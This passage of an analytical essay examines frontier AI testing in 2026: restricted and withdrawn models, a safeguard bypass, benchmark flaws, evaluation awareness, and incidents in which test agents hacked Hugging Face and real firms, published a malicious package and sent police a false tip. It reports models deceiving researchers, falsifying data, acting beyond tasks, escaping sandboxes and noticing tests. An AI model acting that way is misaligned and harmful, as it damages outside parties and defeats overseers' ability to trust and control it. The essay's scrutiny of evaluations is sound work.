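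Leicht also points out that developers can benefit from frightening results, because a model that can do something dangerous is usually capable. This makes it harder to tell how much a result hurt a company when the company itself announces it.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the system card that, "based on these findings", it had limited the model to a small number of partners, who would use it to defend software.

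Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, according to a footnote in the system card. The assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic restricted the model because of a danger that had not triggered its formal thresholds. It had also, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely.

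Anthropic gave up public sales of the model but still earned something from it. It charged partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Those credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because they are valued at the price customers pay, not the cost of running the model.

In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely. Two months later, it released a new model in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave trusted partners Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards removed.

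In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also organised thousands of hours of red-teaming with the US government, the UK institute and private testers. Even 5,000 hours at $300 an hour would cost only $1.5 million. Taking staff away from other projects probably mattered more.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

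President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

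The order mentions no particular test result, but Mythos Preview probably helped to prompt it, since Anthropic says it began working with officials on the new approach about ten weeks before the end of June, soon after it announced the model. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order Trump signed made the scheme voluntary and stated that it authorised no compulsory licence.

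Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected. That Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

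Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The two sides described the Amazon finding differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (quoted in Alan Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as a narrow trick that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also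 find.

Anthropic later tested this claim. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models identified the same flaws and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate. Nearly 80 security specialists asked the government to lift the controls, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. It also quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

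Leicht had described this kind of disagreement as a rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal. One side focuses on the dangerous thing a model did, and the other on the unusual conditions under which it did it. A standard set in advance could have settled which mattered more, for example based on whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that weaker models didn't. Anthropic proposed such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but only after the event.

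The test result that triggered the withdrawal came from Amazon, which found the bypass after the launch. The government's red-teaming before the launch had led to no objection. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Politics may also have influenced the Commerce Department's action. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms restricting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recalls this dispute and argues that the Commerce action was the compulsory approval that the June order had disclaimed. It isn't clear from the public record how much officials were influenced by Amazon's report and how much by their history with Anthropic.

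The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them to use it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of computing power.

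OpenAI was also under pressure, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. A person familiar with the Fable dispute had already told Axios that the government now had "a de-facto licensing regime".

### The secret framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. That deadline explains the timing better than any test result does. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity tests that companies could decline. CBS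 News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Because the government's AI review framework is secret, the cost of testing is hard to judge, and it may fall unevenly. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the largest companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that have seen the framework can prepare for the tests, while smaller competitors have to guess what they involve. However, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the plan would exempt some developers from the review.

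It makes sense to keep the details of a hacking test secret, because publishing the questions would help companies train for them and might help criminals. But secrecy doesn't require one agency to control the whole process. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would make the review slower and more expensive, but the Federation considers that manageable.

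### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's next delays began with its own tests. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

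On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to the test results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own precautions were enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, so releasing a model later than the other could be expensive.

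In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra had reached the critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, with stronger safeguards.

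OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. The company had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff began using it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

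On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without help.

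This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. The decisive results concerned the model's propensities, whereas most of the 2023 testing rules had focused on dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's good results had not carried over to its successor, so a developer can't save much by testing one version and assuming the next will behave the same way.

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than one might expect. The company had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It lost the work that had gone into GPT-6.1 and perhaps a month or two of sales of a better product. A company with no other leading model on sale would find the same decision much harder.

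### When the claim stopped holding

The decisions of 2026 had different causes and very different costs:

| Decision | Who made it | What part test results played | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted, April | Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability drove it | Two months until a public model of the same class |
| Executive order, June | The White House | None named; Mythos Preview probably helped to prompt it | Up to 30 days per model, if the developer takes part |
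| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June | Commerce Department | Amazon's finding triggered it, not official tests | Fable 5 offline for about 18 days |
| Testing framework finished, August | The White House | None known; the June order set the deadline | Unknown |
| Astra slowed, August | OpenAI | Tests and the Hugging Face break-in both contributed | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |
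| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Tests of the model's behaviour drove it | Never released; the next version came in November |

The claim that evaluations were a small burden on industry mostly held from 2023 to early 2026. Companies spent little on them compared with training, others paid for much of the outside testing, and the known delays were short. Some delays may have stayed private, since a company can postpone a launch it hasn't announced. Safeguards were becoming a noticeable expense in 2025 but rarely kept a model off the market.

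Acting on test results became expensive for Anthropic in April 2026 and for OpenAI in August, when their models got so good at hacking that the companies were unwilling to release them as planned. Running a test, even with the added monitoring, still cost little compared with training a model. The companies made most of these release decisions themselves. The government forced one withdrawal, and it relied on export controls rather than a failed official test.

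The continuity argument concerns what companies and governments expected when they chose testing in 2023, so these later burdens don't refute it. That year, Amodei publicly warned the Senate that compulsory tests might slow AI development substantially, but the pledges companies signed then carried little of that risk.

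## Measurement faults carried over from benchmarking

DARPA tested speech systems to find out which made the fewest mistakes. A flawed test can answer that question as long as its flaws affect every system about equally. Suppose a test of hacking ability uses ten networks and understates by two the number each model can break into. A model that can break into eight scores six, a model that can break into six scores four, and the better model still ranks first.

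Alder, the imaginary developer of Heron, has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into at least six networks. It therefore needs to know how many networks Heron can break into, rather than how Heron ranks against other models. If Heron can break into seven but the test shows five, Alder will release it without those safeguards.

Faults that researchers could live with in a ranking therefore become much more serious when the result decides whether a model is safe.

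### Whether the test measures the danger

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that was good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program was detecting the drain. It was therefore identifying patients who had already been treated, which is little help to a doctor. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

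This is a failure of construct validity. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, including the 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, and found many complaints of this kind. One study they cite found that scores on several widely used safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. The problem now affects the law too, because the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

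*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how common the faults are than a review of criticism can. Twenty-nine experts examined the 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, out of 46,114 from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

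Some measurement faults come from reusing old questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are harder for language models.

The experts relied heavily on judgement, and two who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review, which would exclude many tests for dangerous capabilities. It therefore describes the field that companies borrowed from better than the companies' own tests. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability precisely, measure its parts separately, check which kinds of mistake models make, and explain why success on the test should matter outside it.

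*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 concerned hacking. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, mostly because the sorting treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

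The zeros are less surprising than they sound, because the six benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias, and most of their questions have a short answer. A multiple-choice question can't test whether a model can rent a server and copy itself there. The sample did not include tests built for that purpose, such as ARC's and the UK institute's RepliBench. The study's results support its conclusion that a company can't satisfy the Code with public benchmarks alone, but they don't show that nobody tests for these abilities.

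*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates the finding, citing it as showing no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus" when it was based on only six benchmarks.

Caban writes about tests in which a model acts as an agent, which can go wrong in more places. One program may write the tasks, another may play the customer, and a third may judge the result. If the first stage preserves 70% of what the test should measure, the second 80% and the third 75%, the whole test preserves at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban invented these percentages as an illustration and calls the formula a heuristic, but some of the faults behind it are well documented. For example, agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks.

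Caban also found that 26 of the 55 papers chosen for the survey reported no measure of agreement between the judges of such tests that allowed for chance. Caban proposes agreement of at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for any score that decides whether a company may release a model. The people who rated Anthropic's red-team conversations in 2022 reached 0.49 on a similar scale.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

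Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish their test questions. A model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer instead of working it out.

Eriksson and colleagues report an example from 2023, in which two researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. GPT-4 regularly solved problems rated easy if the site had added them before 5 September 2021 but solved none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this, and a 2024 study found that the developers of only nine out of 30 models reported how far their training data overlapped with the tests.

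A developer can get the same effect without any leak. If a test is famous, developers will tend to keep the training methods that raise the score, and may train the model on questions very similar to those in the test. Manheim calls this teaching to the test, and points out that it makes models hard to compare even when nobody has seen the actual questions.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a benchmark wears out. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between AI systems is

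(how closely its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems) × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0, for a question that no developer could have prepared for, to 1, for one that developers have completely absorbed. At an exposure of 0.8, a question keeps only a fifth of its power. As AI systems improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and replacements get more expensive because hard questions have to be written by scarce experts. A private company that makes a good test gets only part of the benefit, so it will spend too little on the next one. Nobody can measure a particular question's exposure precisely, so the formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for correcting a score.

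When developers all train on much the same internet data, leaked test material may affect their models' scores similarly and leave the ranking intact. But for a safety decision, the direction of the error matters. Leaked answers to a hacking test make a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution, while training on the requests used to test whether a model refuses dangerous ones makes it look safer than it is.

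OpenAI could guard against the first kind of error by retesting Astra's hacking ability on recent software flaws. The second kind is harder to rule out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed tests of resistance to manipulation came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also built some tests of obedience only after Astra had finished training. In one, the model met an access error or similar barrier during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have memorised that test, though its training may have included similar situations.

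Secrecy protects a test but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it is good. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions in current use secret while publishing how experts wrote them, who checked them and how the scoring works. They also propose putting an independent body in charge, partly funded with public money. This is close to what DARPA and the Bureau of Standards did in the 1980s.

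### What fifty failures prove

A model that fails at a dangerous task may still be able to do it, because the testers may have set the task up badly or the model may have failed by chance. Its developer would like to conclude from the failure that the model can't do the task, and the argument from inability depends on that step.

Trivial details of the set-up can change a score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and presented each one in 20 ways, varying the capital letters, punctuation and wording of the instruction but not the meaning of the request. They gave every version to 11 models, and another model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst versions. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points.

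These were fairly small models, and larger ones may be steadier. Some of the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 scores is also due to chance. Still, a company that needed 90% to pass could choose a version of the questions that gave it 92%, without changing the model.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't rely on benchmarks. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory for extending a language model's test results to untested cases. Stanovsky and colleagues would instead have regulators classify the uses of AI, require human oversight for risky ones such as medical diagnosis, and require warnings for the rest. This is sensible for a diagnostic tool, but because criminals won't register their uses, it helps less with a general-purpose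 model that one of them might use to design a virus.

Developers who know their models well also make set-up mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests nineteen days after publishing the model's system card, because it had misconfigured the tests.

The role of chance is easier to calculate. Suppose Alder gives Heron 50 independent attempts to break into a network, and all of them fail. If Heron's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is

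(1 − p)^50

A model with a 6% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 4.5% of the time. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so Alder can rule out anything above about 6%. It can't rule out 2%, because a model with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 36% of the time.

Now suppose that a criminal gets hold of this model and can try 100 times. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is

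1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

So Alder has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong with a model that would probably get a persistent criminal into the network. The mistake would hardly show in a ranking, because a model with a 2% success rate and a model with none would both be near the bottom.

When Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. Its predecessor had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data (0.9983^100 ≈ 0.84).

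The obvious remedy is to run more attempts and publish the uncertainty along with the score. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Testers can also report how often a model fails at least once in several attempts, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or an email, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, used a different set of attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario, and estimated that the attacker would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios. The two figures come from different tests and don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the first would probably feel much safer.

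Running one test thousands of times reveals little about how a model will behave in other situations. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a similar test in which the model appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra went after simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI had warned in the system card that a rate of zero in its own test did not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

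### Models that recognise a test

The UK institute cautioned that Astra had often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and had sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. If so, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. The institute also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before breaking the rules, so a model's belief that it is in a test is not very reassuring.

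This problem, called evaluation awareness, didn't affect older benchmarks. A program that labels photographs gives a picture the same label whether it comes from ImageNet or from a customer. Evaluations of language models kept the benchmark format, an artificial task with a grader, which a capable model can often recognise.

Developers have reported the problem in their own system cards since at least 2025. In October of that year, Anthropic declined to give full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail and other serious crimes. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that the model had often written that it was being tested, and had probably noticed at other times without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results as a guide to the model's behavior in real situations.

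Later models show more evaluation awareness. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned testing significantly more often than those of earlier models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and again noted that the model's outputs didn't always mention it.

OpenAI's card for Astra describes a test meant to predict how the model would behave with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. Astra committed 34 serious violations and Sol committed 73, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra may have behaved better because it noticed the test more often, so OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious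 violations. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't remove cases in which a model noticed the test and wrote nothing about it.

Apollo found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Voiced awareness appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older model, at the high setting. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The news site Transformer added that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rates of awareness may be higher still.

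A model that detects a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. It may behave worse if it treats the test as a game with no consequences. Either way, the testers no longer know what they have measured. Even a comparison between two models becomes doubtful when one detects tests more than three times as often as the other.

The most promising remedy so far is to make tests out of real work, as OpenAI did with its past coding tasks. To check that the tests were realistic, OpenAI showed another model pairs of records, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The method suits everyday misbehaviour better than rare catastrophes, because no company has records of ordinary office tasks in which a model could have built a weapon.

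### The measurement trap

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco think these problems have a common cause that better tests won't remove. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be judged, they work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. If a company pays programmers by the line, for example, it will get long programs.

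Gasser and colleagues' main comparison is with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The cars passed without meeting the purpose of the law. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that a model could learn to do it without anyone intending it, because developers train models to score well and models can learn to recognise what earns a good score.

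Gasser and colleagues accept the usual practice of replacing worn-out tests with harder ones as necessary, but they expect the new tests to wear out too. They want regulators to supervise the tests themselves. Each major test would expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still worked. Regulators would keep several measures instead of combining them into one score, since a model can become safer in one respect and worse in another. They would also look for signs that a test is wearing out, such as a sudden jump in scores, top models getting nearly the same score, or gains that don't appear in real use.

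The last part of the article compares AI governance with the Hubble telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a badly shaped mirror. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were faulty too, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

The argument is strong on incentives but overstates the mechanism. Gasser and colleagues write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on. Normally a test doesn't change a model's weights. The developer sees the result and then trains the next version, so the test can be kept out of training. DARPA's withheld recordings worked on that principle for years, which shows that tests can decay at different speeds depending on how they are run.

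The Volkswagen comparison is also only partly supported. The system cards show that models recognise tests, as Volkswagen's software did. They contain much less evidence that models then behave better in order to pass, and no evidence that a developer built one to do so. But the comparison does suggest a good safeguard, which is to measure models in ordinary use. Volkswagen's software changed how the car ran only during a test, so a measurement on an ordinary road would have given a different result.

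### Better measurement, and the case for imperfect tests

Many specialists think that the field hasn't matured yet. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that other industries also had poor tests at first and improved them by comparing the results with what happened in the world. The team included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, one of the two lead authors, had criticised claims of general ability in 2021.

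Cars are one of their examples. Early safety efforts focused on bad drivers. As deaths kept rising, attention turned to how well the car protected people in a crash, and European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Testers had to revise their idea of a safe car as well as their instruments. In the United States, the work also needed an agency with money and the power to enforce standards.

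Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the systems. Good tests are also getting expensive. In 2022, running HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. A researcher could run an older language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours.

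Apollo Research has made a similar case for a "science of evals", comparing the field with early aviation, which took decades to move from experiments to agreed standards backed by statistics. When Apollo tested Astra, it did not report the low rates of misbehaviour as good news, as a less careful evaluator would have. Its verdict shows both the value of a scientific approach and how far the field still is from such standards.

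Weidinger and colleagues also mention the thermometer, which people improved alongside their understanding of heat. The analogy with AI breaks down because water doesn't change its temperature when someone is about to measure it. Cars are a closer analogy, since manufacturers do respond to tests. Car testing still saves lives even though carmakers can cheat, which counts against the gloomier reading of the measurement trap. In practice the two camps want many of the same things, including regular revision of the tests, several kinds of evidence and checks against real use. They disagree about whether the tests will ever become reliable enough for a regulator to stop worrying about them.

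Manheim has less patience with the dispute, arguing that people can go wrong by trusting evaluations but also by ignoring them, as some did when they kept insisting that AI would never do things it was already doing. Policymakers have to make decisions, and without tests they will rely on impressions. Even a poor test is informative to a reader who knows how it was done, and the first piece of evidence on a question is usually the most valuable. Manheim asks only that testers publish which version of the model they tested, with what tools and how, and explain what the result means for the risk in question.

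This argument is convincing as a reason not to abandon testing, but weaker as a reason to make testing the main tool, because governments have alternatives. They can require a company to secure its model against theft, or to pay for the harm it causes, without knowing how the model scores on any test. A poor test can also be worse than no test if its errors mostly point one way, since an official who may be cautious without information may not be after seeing a misleading pass.

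A flawed test is generally better evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, weak elicitation and a small sample can't account for the success, although a leaked answer might. If the model fails, almost any of the faults described here could be the reason. Successes led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but most decisions to release a model rely on failures.

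## What testing before release left out

Even if every result was accurate, including the score of eight networks out of ten, Alder's tests covered only one version of Heron, on test machines, in the weeks before its launch. A regulator who read the results wouldn't learn how Alder's staff had been using Heron since the spring, what customers would connect it to, or whether anyone at Alder would act on a warning.

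People who rely on a check just before release also assume that a model can do little harm until then. In 2026 several models did harm before release, while people were testing them.

### The accidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for hacking ability had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

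Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service. They read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, inside OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face came in July.

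Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment.

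In the case Anthropic considered most damaging, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of customer and business data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed nothing.

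That search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude's reasoning kept describing the real systems as simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the set-up.

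Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, later described a milder set of cases, some involving websites of US government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented witness statement. The police system marked the message as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the message for more than two months.

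| Models | Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | January | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an Anthropic research model | Three organisations, and others that installed the malicious package | From April | 24 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI research model | Hugging Face, users of two other services, and OpenAI | July, after warning signs in May and June | July |
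| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September |

Other testers had similar trouble. Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system because a testing company had made a set-up mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

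Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it announced in August was part of the same response. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

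Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and resumed them with stronger isolation and monitoring. After the October cases, it also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic will not restore access until monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

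The capability tests had not underestimated the models. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) explains that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect models capable of such an attack. The companies had measured this ability but hadn't adequately prepared for models to use it during testing. Anthropic's behaviour tests did fail. The company conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

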